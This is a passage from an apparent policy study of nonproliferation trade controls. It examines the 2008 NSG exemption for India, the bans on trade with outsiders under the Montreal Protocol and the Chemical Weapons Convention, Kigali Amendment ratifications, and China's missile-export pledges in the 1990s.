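The larger weakness is in how the rules treat material that moves between inspected and uninspected plants. If India loads some safeguarded fuel into a reactor that is not on the list, the IAEA applies safeguards there for as long as the fuel is present, but the plutonium produced may be partly exempt. If safeguarded fuel supplied 20 percent of the fissionable isotopes in the reactor, only 20 percent of the new plutonium would stay under safeguards. The exemption ends once that share reaches 30 percent. With the IAEA's consent, India may also withdraw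 safeguarded material by substituting the same element with at least as much fissionable content. Substitution is less troubling than the exemption because it does not reduce the quantity under safeguards, but it makes the material's origin harder to trace.

The Belfer Center describes three streams in India's nuclear programme: civilian plants under safeguards, civilian plants outside them, and military plants. The unsafeguarded civilian plants can exchange material with the other two streams. Carlson (2018), in *India's Nuclear Safeguards*, calls the result an "unverified grey zone" and concludes that inspectors cannot establish whether safeguarded material is benefiting the military programme. Carlson also observes that the nuclear-weapon states' own safeguards agreements do not allow this kind of mixing.

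Supplier countries have trouble checking for themselves whether India respects their conditions on nuclear material. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and the European Union normally require a buyer to track the material they supply so that they can check this. India refused, saying that IAEA safeguards were enough, but the IAEA does not distinguish material by country of origin. American officials eventually found that they could avoid the dispute by supplying only finished fuel assemblies for American-built reactors and using operating data to calculate how much plutonium the fuel produced.

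### An Additional Protocol about exports

The IAEA drew up the Model Additional Protocol in the 1990s to help it find nuclear activities that governments had not declared. A state that accepts the full version reports on research, imports, uranium mining and much else, and lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. India's version includes neither the visits nor the sampling. The model has 30 reporting obligations, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials found only one new obligation in India's text, which is to report exports of more than 10 tons of uranium or 20 tons of thorium a year to states without nuclear weapons.

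In September 2008, India wrote to the IAEA to say which measures it would accept, and the agency drafted India's Additional Protocol accordingly (Crail 2009, *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol*). This broke no IAEA rule, because the agency's board had earlier allowed "other states", meaning those that are neither nuclear-weapon states nor under comprehensive safeguards, to choose from the measures in the Model Additional Protocol as nuclear-weapon states do (Varadarajan 2009).

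In its 2005 statement with Washington, India promised to conclude an Additional Protocol "with respect to" its civilian facilities, but the protocol it signed applies to no facilities at all. Carlson therefore accuses India of reneging. Russia's and China's protocols are also limited, but they at least cover the facilities that work with non-nuclear-weapon states. The American ambassador to the IAEA reported in 2009 that agency staff saw India's draft as a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil.

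Sethi (2014), in *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol*, defends India's protocol. She points to provisions such as multiple-entry visas, which make short-notice inspections possible, and unattended monitoring at designated civilian sites. She adds that all nuclear powers keep inspectors away from facilities that matter to national security. These provisions make inspections at listed plants more effective, but they do not help inspectors find plants that India has not listed. This gap matters less in India, which openly says that it has military plants, than in a state that has renounced nuclear weapons, where a secret enrichment plant would be a sign of cheating.

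### Whether the suppliers could have got more

Carlson judges India by Singh's 2005 statement that India was ready to assume the responsibilities of leading nuclear countries such as the United States. The five nuclear-weapon states have a treaty obligation to pursue disarmament, have signed the test ban treaty and host its monitoring stations. Four of them have formally declared that they have stopped producing material for weapons, and analysts believe that China has stopped too. None of this is true of India, which withdrew its approval for four monitoring stations on its territory. Carlson does credit India with placing a larger proportion of its facilities under safeguards than Russia or China. The IAEA also inspects every listed Indian facility, but only some of the eligible facilities in the nuclear-weapon states.

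The Indian government replied that limits on its weapons were never part of the deal. According to the separation plan, both governments had agreed that the purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme" but to resume civil trade. On the day of the exemption, Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called it a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". Sethi argues that India has kept to the letter and spirit of the NPT better than many of its members. But if the exemption rewarded past conduct, the suppliers had less reason to expect new controls in return.

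The Bush administration hoped to draw India towards international standards, and it asked for more than it got. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2008), American negotiators sought safeguards on every electricity-producing reactor, or else a halt to production of material for weapons, and India refused both. Carlson calls the outcome a lost opportunity, which assumes that India would eventually have given way. Its shortage of uranium makes that plausible, but India had also lived with restrictions for three decades, and its leaders had told Parliament that the breeder reactors were not negotiable. If the refusal was firm, holding out for more would have brought no additional reactors under inspection, instead of the eight that the deal added.

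Even with inspections, uranium imports may help India's arsenal. When a listed reactor burns foreign uranium, the Indian uranium it would have used becomes available for plants outside safeguards. Carlson reports that Indians see this as an advantage of the deal. The News International's *India and the NSG*, a Pakistani commentary, argues that suppliers may therefore be violating their promise in Article I not to assist another country's weapons programme. Inspections of the listed reactors cannot show whether the Indian uranium goes to weapons, because that uranium never enters them. The arrangement did more to keep imported material out of weapons than to limit the number of weapons India could build.

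### One exception, or criteria for all

The exemption is weak in principle. NPT members had agreed in 1995 that new nuclear supplies should go only to states with comprehensive safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 2008, many of the same governments waived that condition for India, which met neither part. In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, this is a failure of integrity. The suppliers gave public reasons, including India's record and its energy needs, but other countries also need energy, and the text sets no standard for how good a record has to be.

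Goldschmidt wrote that the nuclear policy community "widely believes" the exemption undermines the regime's credibility. This is specialist opinion, which is weaker evidence than the behaviour of governments. The Suppliers Group's decision was formally unanimous, but WILPF (2008), the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, alleged that Washington had strong-armed six governments that opposed the exemption. New Zealand's disarmament minister described the first round of talks more diplomatically, as "robust and constructive", according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008).

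By 2011 India wanted to join the Group as a full member, with American support. Goldschmidt proposed using the occasion to repair some of the damage, and listed fourteen conditions for any state outside the NPT:

- On the NPT's own duties, the applicant would accept the obligations of the five nuclear powers under Articles I, III.2 and VI.
- On inspection, it would offer for safeguards every new facility outside existing military sites, ratify an Additional Protocol and not be in material breach of its safeguards agreement.
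- On exports, it would have effective laws and penalties, and would refuse nuclear goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state without comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol. It would also share information about refused sales, follow the missile export rules and carry out Security Council resolutions such as 1540.
- On weapons, it would ratify the test ban treaty, refrain from testing in the meantime and support negotiations, with a five-year target, to end production of nuclear material for bombs.
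- On security, it would join the conventions on protecting nuclear material and suppressing nuclear terrorism.

India already met several of these conditions, such as the moratorium on tests, and it joined the missile regime as a full member in 2016. The hard conditions are the commitment to disarmament, the test ban and the inspection of new facilities. To make these easier to accept, Goldschmidt proposed that India's ratification of the test ban take effect only when the United States and China ratified, and that a test by another state in the region could justify withdrawal. India could also keep expanding its existing military sites. He acknowledged that some members of the Group might not meet all the conditions themselves, which gives an applicant grounds to complain of a double standard.

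A separate treaty would bind states outside the NPT more firmly than admission criteria would. Avner Cohen and Thomas Graham's *An NPT for Non-Members*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2004, proposed an agreement under which India, Israel and Pakistan would support non-proliferation from outside the NPT. It would treat all three alike, unlike the 2008 exemption. It would also have required Israel to acknowledge a nuclear status that it has never confirmed. India could act alone in 2005, but a three-state agreement needed the consent of Israel, whose government did not want its weapons discussed.

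Pakistan asked for an arrangement like India's, and President Bush answered in 2006 that the two countries had different needs and histories. The Khan network's nuclear exports were a reason to treat Pakistan differently, but a published condition on export records could have excluded Pakistan on those grounds and shown it what to change. Pakistan has since argued for criteria open to every state outside the NPT.

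China, meanwhile, went on building reactors for Pakistan. When it joined the Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already built one at Chashma and agreed to build another. In 2010 it confirmed the sale of two more, and larger ones at Karachi followed. China said its earlier agreements covered the sales, which several other suppliers doubted, and it never asked the Group for an exemption. The Indian exemption made it harder for the governments that had just granted it to object, though it cannot have caused the cooperation, which began in the early 1990s. IAEA safeguards cover the Chinese-built reactors but not Pakistan's military plants.

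India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan followed within days. China insisted on a common approach to applicants outside the NPT, and several smaller members reportedly wanted criteria as well. The plenary in Seoul that June reached no decision. In December, a former chairman, Rafael Grossi, circulated a draft of nine commitments, which critics considered so general that India could claim to have met them already. Because the Group decides by consensus, a single member can block an application, so India, once admitted, could keep Pakistan out indefinitely. To prevent this, Grossi's draft would have required an applicant from outside the NPT to agree not to block another.

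The deadlock over India's membership has outlasted several American administrations. In his 2018 paper, Carlson thought consensus was unlikely unless India amended its separation plan and safeguards agreement. India has had little reason to do so, because the exemption already lets it buy what it needs, and membership would add only status and a voice in the rules. By granting the exemption first, the suppliers left themselves only the smaller benefit to bargain with. In 2026 India was still collecting endorsements, including one from Slovakia's government, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. India has found it easier to join groups where China has no veto. In February it joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on technology supply chains, according to the Associated Press' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains* (2026).

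### What other governments did afterwards

The exemption could hardly have discouraged states from joining the NPT, because almost every state already belonged: 189 had ratified it as of 2008, by WILPF's count. Israel and Pakistan had stayed out for their own reasons, and India had refused to join for forty years. The remaining possible signs of harm are withdrawals from the treaty and resistance to new duties.

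Withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not support the charge against the Indian exemption, because no government has given the exemption as its reason for leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, two and a half years before Bush and Singh's statement. Iranian politicians have threatened to leave too, citing sanctions and attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

The exemption for India also does not appear to have stopped NPT members from accepting stricter inspection, although more might have done so without it. Crail counted 90 countries with Additional Protocols in force in March 2009, when the IAEA approved India's, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials counted 123 in May 2014. Some important states did hold out. Brazil's defence strategy of December 2008 ruled out further NPT obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt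 has long cited Israel's position outside the treaty, an objection that does concern unequal treatment of outsiders but is much older than the deal with India.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has not exempted any other country since it exempted India in 2008. A second exemption would have encouraged other governments to hold out for the same terms, so the suppliers' restraint may have limited the damage from the first. The deadlock over India's membership has had a similar effect by showing that recognition does not guarantee full acceptance.

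The results of earlier NPT Review Conferences do not fit an explanation of the treaty's wider troubles centred on India, though the exemption might still bear some blame. Members hold these conferences about every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The 2005 conference failed two months before the joint statement, and the 2010 conference, the first after the exemption, agreed on a detailed plan of action. The three conferences since then have ended without a final document, most recently in May 2026.

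The immediate disputes at the treaty's review conferences also concerned matters other than the Indian exemption. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a text on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked a document that referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which its forces had seized from Ukraine. The 2026 conference met a few months after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired, and less than a year after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Members who believed that the nuclear powers applied the rules selectively could also cite the Indian exemption, but by 2026 they had larger and more recent examples.

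## Trade bans on outsiders in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

The nuclear exporters refused to supply India under an informal rule, then waived the rule for India alone. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention write their bans on trade with outsiders into the treaty text, which binds every member. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members may exempt an outsider from the ban if it keeps to the same limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons and has no such exemption. Almost every state now belongs to both treaties, and the dates on which states ratified provide some evidence that the trade bans led them to join, though less than one might expect.

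### What ozone treaty members may not trade

Members have extended the trade rules each time they added a group of chemicals to the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the current text. The main bans are listed below.

| Chemicals | Typical uses | Ban on imports from outsiders | Ban on exports to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original CFCs and halons (Annex A) | Refrigerants, aerosols, fire extinguishers | 1 January 1990 | 1 January 1993 |
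| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform (Annex B) | Solvents, chemical manufacture | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs (Annex C, Group I) | Refrigerants, insulating foam | 1 January 2004 | 1 January 2004 |
| HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate (Annex F) | Refrigerants | 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2033 |

For the original chemicals, outside countries that made CFCs lost their customers in member countries three years before outside countries that bought CFCs lost their suppliers there.

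The bans also cover products that contain the chemicals. Members were to list products containing the original chemicals by 1992, and those that did not object to the list had to stop importing these products from outsiders within a year. An outsider that made no CFCs could therefore still be unable to sell these members refrigerators that contained them. Members also had to study whether they could ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Such a ban would have threatened much of the electronics trade.

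Members of the ozone treaty must discourage the export to outsiders of technology for making ozone-depleting chemicals, and may not give new subsidies for such exports. But they can still sell outsiders equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, and technology for developing substitutes, to help those that want to cut their use.

Article 4 defines non-parties separately for each chemical. A state that joined the 1987 Protocol but never ratified the amendment on HCFCs is a party for CFCs but a non-party for HCFCs. Most of the states that later asked for exemptions were in this position.

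### The exemption for outsiders that comply

Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, members may trade with an outsider if the Meeting of the Parties, their annual conference, finds that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and with Article 4 itself. The outsider must also have submitted the data that members report. Because it has to comply with Article 4, it must refuse to trade with other outsiders, so it cannot profit by passing goods between them and members. The 1987 wording, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), covered only imports from the exempted state. The London Amendment of 1990 added exports to that state, which matter more to a country that buys its refrigerants abroad.

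Exemption was a worse deal than membership for a poor country. A developing country that joined could delay its limits by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. From 1991 it could also get money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of compliance. The exemption in paragraph 8 offers neither benefit, so on a literal reading, a poor outsider had to meet the rich members' timetable at its own expense. In the payoff model, this makes the cost c higher outside the treaty than inside, which strongly discourages states from choosing exemption over membership.

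In November 1992, a few weeks before the export ban on the original chemicals began, the members used the paragraph to exempt Colombia, which had not joined the Protocol. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B*, they found Colombia in full compliance based on the data it had submitted. The exemption ran from 1 January 1993 until the treaty entered into force for Colombia, which joined that December.

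The other decision, *Decision IV/17C*, offered any outsider a provisional exemption. A state had until 31 March 1993 to notify the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, that it was in full compliance and to send supporting data. Members could then keep exporting to it until their next meeting, when they would make a final decision with any comments from their Implementation Committee. An outsider could therefore benefit before anyone had judged its data. Officials dealing with Hong Kong, then a British territory, took an interest. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a 1993 paper, set out the data Hong Kong would need to send to count as a party before trade controls took effect against it on 10 August.

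The open offer lasted about a year. In November 1993, under *Decision V/3*, the members had the Secretariat tell outsiders who had sent data that the trade restrictions applied to all non-parties. They extended the exemption only for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had asked for time to finish ratifying the London Amendment. All four already belonged to the 1987 Protocol, and *Decision IV/17A* had made clear that the export ban on the original chemicals did not apply to such states. They did, however, stand to lose access to the newer chemicals in Annex B.

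All four states had shown that they complied in 1992, but to keep the exemption they had to send figures for 1993 by March 1994. By October 1994 only Poland and Turkey still needed it, and *Decision VI/4* required another year's data from them. Jordan ratified in 1993, Malta in 1994 and Turkey in 1995. Poland had also said it would ratify in 1995, but did so in 1996.

Paragraph 8 does not mention an intention to join. The members could have exempted any compliant outsider indefinitely, but in practice they exempted only governments that were already moving to join. They later wrote this condition into *Decision XV/3* (2003), as the ban on trade in HCFCs approached. Industrialised states outside the relevant amendments could be exempted from the ban until the end of the 2005 meeting if, by 31 March 2004, they notified the Secretariat that they intended to ratify "as soon as possible", certified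 their compliance and sent data.

Developing countries were originally due to face the HCFC trade ban in 2016, when their own limits would begin. The members brought those limits forward to 2013, and *Decision XX/9* (2008) moved the ban to the same date. Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua missed the deadline for ratifying. From 1 January 2013, the members exempted them from the ban under *Decision XXIV/2*, after all seven had reported that ratification was under way. The exemption expired at the end of the next annual meeting, and any state wanting more time had to reapply every year. By November 2014 all seven had ratified, and Mauritania was the only member of the Protocol still outside the amendment.

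Every state that the members exempted by name in these decisions later ratified, most within two years, which is about as good a record on the incentive to join as recognition could have. But these states had no objection to the rules and were waiting for a parliament or a ministry to finish its work, so they were easy cases. Their record does not show how the exemption would have affected a government that preferred to stay out, because the members stopped offering it to such governments in 1993.

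The exemption also did well on legitimacy. The members named the exempt states, but under a published rule that showed applicants what they had to submit. Governments could build the rule into their own laws, as New Zealand did in its *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000*, which define a "complying country" as one the parties have found in full compliance. Bans that distinguish countries by conduct are easier to defend under world trade law, which forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries in the same position. No government has brought a trade dispute over the ozone bans.

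The checks on compliance were weak. The members relied on figures that the states supplied themselves. In 2012 they exempted six of the seven countries on the basis of the Implementation Committee's general report, although the Committee had not specifically considered their cases under paragraph 8. Official figures can also be wrong. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a gap between the emissions of one gas, HFC-23, that countries report and the amount that atmospheric monitoring suggests. Such errors matter less for a refrigerant than they would for a weapon, because no single country's cheating could quickly undo the treaty's work.

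### Taiwan and the ozone limits

Taiwan's large electronics industry cleaned its products with CFC solvents and sold most of those products to members of the Protocol, which Taiwan could not join. None of these decisions exempts Taiwan, and paragraph 8 applies to a "State not party", a term most members would not accept for Taiwan.

Taiwan's government adopted the limits anyway, through domestic law. It ended ordinary production and imports of CFCs at the start of 1996, the date that applied to industrialised members, and followed their timetable for HCFCs too. It did not claim the ten-year delay that many of its Asian neighbours received. Taiwanese officials still follow the annual meetings and write detailed reports on them for their government.

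The most obvious explanation for Taiwan's restraint is fear of losing export markets, though a government that wanted international acceptance also had reason to comply. Either way, the threat of a ban seems to have changed Taiwan's conduct even though Taiwan could not join the treaty. Taiwan still did not receive the formal finding of compliance that Colombia received for submitting its data. The system was otherwise fair and its criteria were open, but its legitimacy was weakened because the one outsider that could never join had no way to apply for that finding.

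### The chemical weapons treaty's stricter ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their chemical weapons, never make new ones and accept inspections of their chemical industry. Many of the ingredients have civilian uses, so the Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with outsiders |
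|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons and close precursors with hardly any civilian use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | None since 29 April 1997 |
| 2: chemicals with some civilian use, but not in very large quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | End-use certificates until 29 April 2000, none since then |
| 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics; triethanolamine, for detergents and cosmetics | Exports only with an end-use certificate |

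The government of the receiving state must issue the certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals. In it, the government must promise that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and not transferred onward, and must list their types, quantities and uses, along with the users' names and addresses. Members agreed to consider stricter measures five years after the Convention took effect. They have discussed such measures since then but have not banned exports of Schedule 3 chemicals. In 2000 they also softened the Schedule 2 ban by exempting products that contain only small concentrations of the chemicals.

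The Convention has no exemption like the one in paragraph 8. A member cannot buy a Schedule 2 chemical from an outsider, however well the outsider behaves. This must be partly because good conduct is harder to prove with chemical weapons. An outsider can use production and trade figures to show that it uses fewer CFCs, and a modest error in them does little harm, but figures cannot rule out a hidden stock of nerve gas. An exemption would have required inspections, and a state willing to accept full inspection would usually have little reason not to join.

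The ban had two deadlines, so the dates on which states joined are relevant. Eighty-seven states had ratified when the Convention entered into force, including the United States, which had ratified four days earlier. American chemical manufacturers had lobbied for ratification, and their trade association warned that staying out could put up to $600 million in annual sales at risk. Senators also had to weigh whether the United States would have a seat on the new organisation's governing council, and whether it could credibly ask others to give up weapons it had already decided to destroy. Russia, Iran and Pakistan ratified later in 1997, after the United States but before the ban on Schedule 2 trade took effect.

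A smaller cluster of countries joined before the second deadline, with Kazakhstan, Colombia, Malaysia and Yugoslavia all joining in March and April 2000. The timing suggests that the ban may have influenced them, and it would have affected chemical users in Malaysia and Colombia. But several other countries joined later that year, after the ban had begun, and both groups are too small to show whether the ban led countries to join.

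The most dangerous late joiners joined for other reasons. Libya joined in 2004 as part of its decision to give up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq joined in 2009 under a new government. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. International investigators later attributed further chemical attacks to Syrian forces. The threat led Syria to join but did not make it comply, which is the problem of false membership that Verdier's model predicts.

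By 2025 four states remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel had signed in 1993 but never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. Egypt has long linked joining to Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel has a substantial chemical industry and has borne the cost of the Schedule 2 ban for a quarter of a century. For these governments, security matters more than the trade losses that members have been willing to impose.

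Taiwan fares worse under the Chemical Weapons Convention than under the ozone rules. Since 2000, its manufacturers have been unable to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with members, whatever their government promises, so they have had to find substitutes or do without. They can still import Schedule 3 bulk chemicals if the exporting country accepts a certificate from the authorities in Taipei. This has limited the damage, since a large industry needs these chemicals most. A ban on Schedule 3 exports would be much more serious, and Taiwanese firms have faced that possibility since the Convention began.

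The Schedule 2 ban gives Taiwan no incentive to join the Convention, because Taiwan cannot join. In the payoff model, the ban lowers f for an outsider that cannot choose membership instead. The ban may still have some value as a precaution, since it keeps weapon ingredients away from territory that the Convention's inspectors have no right to enter. But Taiwan has repeatedly said it is willing to keep the rules, and members could make that precaution less necessary by agreeing on a way to check that it does.

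### How much the bans explain

Barrett's theory of trade sanctions backed by a minimum participation clause fits the ozone treaty well. The Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states representing two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so its members made up most of the market by the time the bans began. Members seldom had to enforce the bans against any important state, either because the threat worked or because few states needed to be threatened.

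The ban's effect is hard to isolate because other incentives to join changed at about the same time. The members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund in 1990, the year the first import ban began, and it started work in 1991. Chemical companies were also bringing substitutes to market. In the model, all three made joining more attractive: the ban lowered f, the Fund raised the benefits of membership and the substitutes lowered c. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but those dates are not enough to separate the three effects.

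Their bargaining is a better clue. Both refused to sign in the 1980s, asked for money and technology, and joined after the Fund was in place. They also had large home markets and made their own CFCs, so a ban would have hurt them less than it would have hurt a small importer. South Korea, by contrast, sold refrigerators, cars and electronics to the members. It also joined in 1992, ten months before the export ban. The bans probably did most to persuade exporters like South Korea, while the Fund was at least as important as the bans for the larger developing countries.

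Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* reports that Durwood Zaelke, who heads the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, an environmental group, credits the treaty's binding schedules, which gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, along with longer timetables and the Fund for poorer countries. His reported remarks do not mention the trade bans. His explanation is persuasive for manufacturers, but the schedules could create a dependable market for substitutes only if production did not move to countries outside the treaty, which the bans were also meant to prevent. The bans may have done as much to keep members in the treaty as to bring outsiders in, because a member's industry had less to fear from competitors who ignored the limits.

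The HCFC deadline of 2013 is clearer evidence, because the Fund had existed for two decades by then and the states concerned already belonged to the Protocol. Seven governments reported that they were hurrying to ratify just as the ban was about to apply to them, and all of them finished within two years. The ban evidently got slow governments to ratify, but it may not have changed much in their factories, since the members had already found these states in compliance.

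The case that a trade ban brings states into a treaty is weaker for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention has no counterpart to the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, yet 193 states belong. Most of them had no chemical weapons and little chemical industry, so they gave up almost nothing by joining and needed little persuasion. The prospect of lost sales helped win over the United States and may have led a few others to join sooner, in 2000. States whose governments valued the weapons, or hoped to bargain with their refusal to join, joined only after a war, a change of government or a military threat, or never joined.

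Verdier's finding that NPT ratifications slowed while the exporters were divided is uncertain, but it supports the same conclusion as the ozone evidence. In all three regimes, trade restrictions seem to get states to join sooner when they have no strong reason to refuse, and to have little effect when they do.

### The Kigali Amendment, a ban with a date in 2033

In October 2016 the ozone treaty's members met in Kigali and agreed to reduce HFCs, the gases that had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in most new refrigerators and air conditioners. The limits took effect on 1 January 2019. According to the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the ban on HFC trade with outsiders begins on 1 January 2033, provided that at least seventy states have ratified. This condition applies Barrett's minimum participation clause to the ban itself,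 so that members threaten outsiders with a ban only once there are enough members for the ban to hurt them.

They reached that number in April 2019, when Montenegro became the seventieth state to ratify. This count leaves out the European Union, whose ratification does not count towards the threshold. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists the date of every ratification up to 31 October 2025. The yearly totals below include the Union.

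| Year | Ratifications | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 23 | 23 |
| 2018 | 42 | 65 |
| 2019 | 26 | 91 |
| 2020 | 21 | 112 |
| 2021 | 17 | 129 |
| 2022 | 17 | 146 |
| 2023 | 9 | 155 |
| 2024 | 8 | 163 |
| 2025, to October | 6 | 169 |

Sixty-five members had ratified before the limits began, when the ban was still fourteen years away. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. A deadline in 2033 is unlikely to explain why so many states ratified in 2018, though a distant ban can influence a government that plans ahead. Before the United States ratified in October 2022, American supporters of ratification warned that companies would lose export markets if the country stayed out.

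Funding and the limits themselves fit the ratification dates better than the trade ban does. The Multilateral Fund required developing countries to ratify, or to promise formally that they would, before it paid for projects to reduce HFCs. Ten countries, most of them very hot, have a later timetable, with their first limit in 2028. Seven of the ten have ratified, six of them in 2024 or 2025: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. These six seem to have waited until their own obligations were close.

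The 22 remaining states include Iran, Iraq, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen, whose governments have had to deal with wars, but also Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Monaco and Qatar. According to Tehran Times' *MOP38*, the head of Iran's ozone office told the November 2026 meeting that American and Israeli attacks had delayed ratification. None of the states seems to object to the amendment in principle. The Ozone Secretariat missed its target of universal ratification by that meeting, although seven states, including Israel and Malta, had joined in the previous year.

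The effect of the ban should be easier to separate from the effect of funding in the next few years, because funding is falling. The members agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier periods. The Fund had a record $965 million for the previous three years, and the treaty's technical panel had estimated the new requirement at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported during the negotiations. If ratifications pick up in 2031 and 2032 without a large increase in funding, the approaching ban will be the most likely cause.

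The ban should be a strong incentive to join by 2033. Developing members will still be allowed 90 percent of their baseline use of HFCs that year, whichever timetable they follow. Outsiders will be unable to buy HFCs from members, which include all the large producers, among them China, the United States, India and Japan. A developing country that stays out to avoid a small reduction could therefore find itself without refrigerant for the air conditioners it already has.

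Paragraph 8 will also apply to HFCs. A country that keeps to the limits but cannot get ratification through a wartime parliament could ask for an exemption. The members would then have to decide whether to keep requiring, as they have since 1993, that an exempted country be about to join.

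## China's pledge to follow the missile export rules without joining

In the 1990s the United States waived sanctions on Chinese firms in return for China's promises to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of missile exporters that China had not joined. This was less than the ozone treaty required of outsiders, which had to send its members figures to be exempted from the trade bans. The United States and China arranged no inspections, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence agencies to learn whether China kept its promises.

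### An export group without inspectors

The G7 countries set up the regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They share guidelines and a list of controlled goods, the Annex. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts such as rocket stages and guidance systems. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to any sale of these. Category II covers less capable systems and many goods with civilian uses, such as propellants and navigation instruments. Governments have more freedom to sell these.

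Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022) explain in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* that the guidelines are politically rather than legally binding. Each government decides for itself on each export. Members run the regime by consensus, with the French foreign ministry as their point of contact instead of a secretariat. They exchange intelligence and tell one another which licences they have refused. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the regime has no procedure for dealing with violations, so a member with a complaint can only consult the other government or raise the matter at the annual meeting. Nobody inspects members or outsiders that follow the guidelines, so a state does not avoid inspection by staying out.

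### The early pledges and the M-11 missiles

China made its promises to the United States, which had its own law requiring sanctions on foreign firms that spread missile technology.

| Date | What China promised or did | What remained unclear | What the United States gave | How problems came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 and February 1992 | To abide by the regime | Whether this included the Annex | A waiver of sanctions on two state firms | US intelligence on missiles in Pakistan |
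| October 1994 | To export no missile inherently capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km | How far the promise covered parts and technology | A waiver of sanctions on the aerospace ministry and its firms | US intelligence on aid to Pakistan and Iran |
| November 2000 | To help no country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export rules | The date of the rules, and the fate of contracts already signed | A waiver for past transfers, and a resumption of satellite licensing | US findings and press reports on shipments to Pakistan |
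| August 2002 | Published export regulations and a control list | How strictly officials would apply them | A welcome, but no waiver | Further US findings against Chinese firms |

The main public record is *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), by Shirley Kan, an analyst at the research service of the US Congress. Kan reports that China delivered 34 M-11 ballistic missiles to Pakistan in November 1992, nine months after its second promise. President George H. W. Bush had approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan two months before the delivery. China has at times linked its missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan, but Kan thinks it had probably planned this delivery before Bush approved the sale.

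The M-11 had an advertised range of about 280 kilometres with a payload of about 800 kilograms. This was just under the regime's range limit, so China could claim that the missile fell outside the rules, even though it could fly further with a lighter warhead. China's 1994 promise addressed this by covering any missile "inherently capable" of reaching the limits, whatever its advertised range.

American officials disagreed about what else China had accepted. In 1996 the State Department wrote that China had committed itself to both the guidelines and the Annex. In 2000 a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines. Without the Annex, a promise to follow the guidelines does little to define which parts a firm may sell. It was also unclear whether China accepted a 1993 revision that extended the rules beyond missiles for nuclear weapons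 to those for chemical and biological weapons.

The United States imposed new sanctions in August 1993, but only for Category II goods. It did not determine until 2000, eight years after the delivery, that Pakistan had received complete M-11s. By then it was about to waive the penalties in return for another Chinese pledge.

### The pledge of 2000

Washington's main leverage over China was its control of satellite exports. American companies wanted to launch their satellites on Chinese rockets, and each satellite needed an export licence. In 1998 President Clinton's advisers reportedly proposed allowing more launches and supporting China's membership of the regime in return for effective Chinese controls on missile exports. China said only that it was "actively studying" whether to join. Washington suspended satellite licences in February 2000.

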